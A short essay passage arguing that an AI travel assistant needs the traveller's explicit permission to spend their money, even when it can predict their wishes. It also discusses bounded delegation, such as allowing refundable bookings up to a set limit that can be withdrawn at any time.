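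The assistant would still need permission to spend the traveller's money, because permission does more than provide information. Someone who takes a neighbour's car without asking doesn't have permission, even if the neighbour would have agreed. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that the patient would want it are one exception, but unlike the assistant, they can't ask.

Consent also protects people from predictors that are less accurate than their owners claim. The traveller can't inspect the assistant's reasoning, and the company behind it may earn a commission on the hotel. If a company could justify a charge by saying the customer would have bought the item anyway, the charge would be very hard to dispute.

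However, people can give consent without approving every decision. According to Doerfler, Sunstein argues that forcing people to choose when they would rather delegate is itself paternalistic. The traveller could allow the assistant to book anything refundable up to £2,000, tell it to ask about everything else, and withdraw the permission at any time. Even if the assistant could predict perfectly which trip they wanted, without any description, the traveller would still have to decide how much of the booking to delegate.
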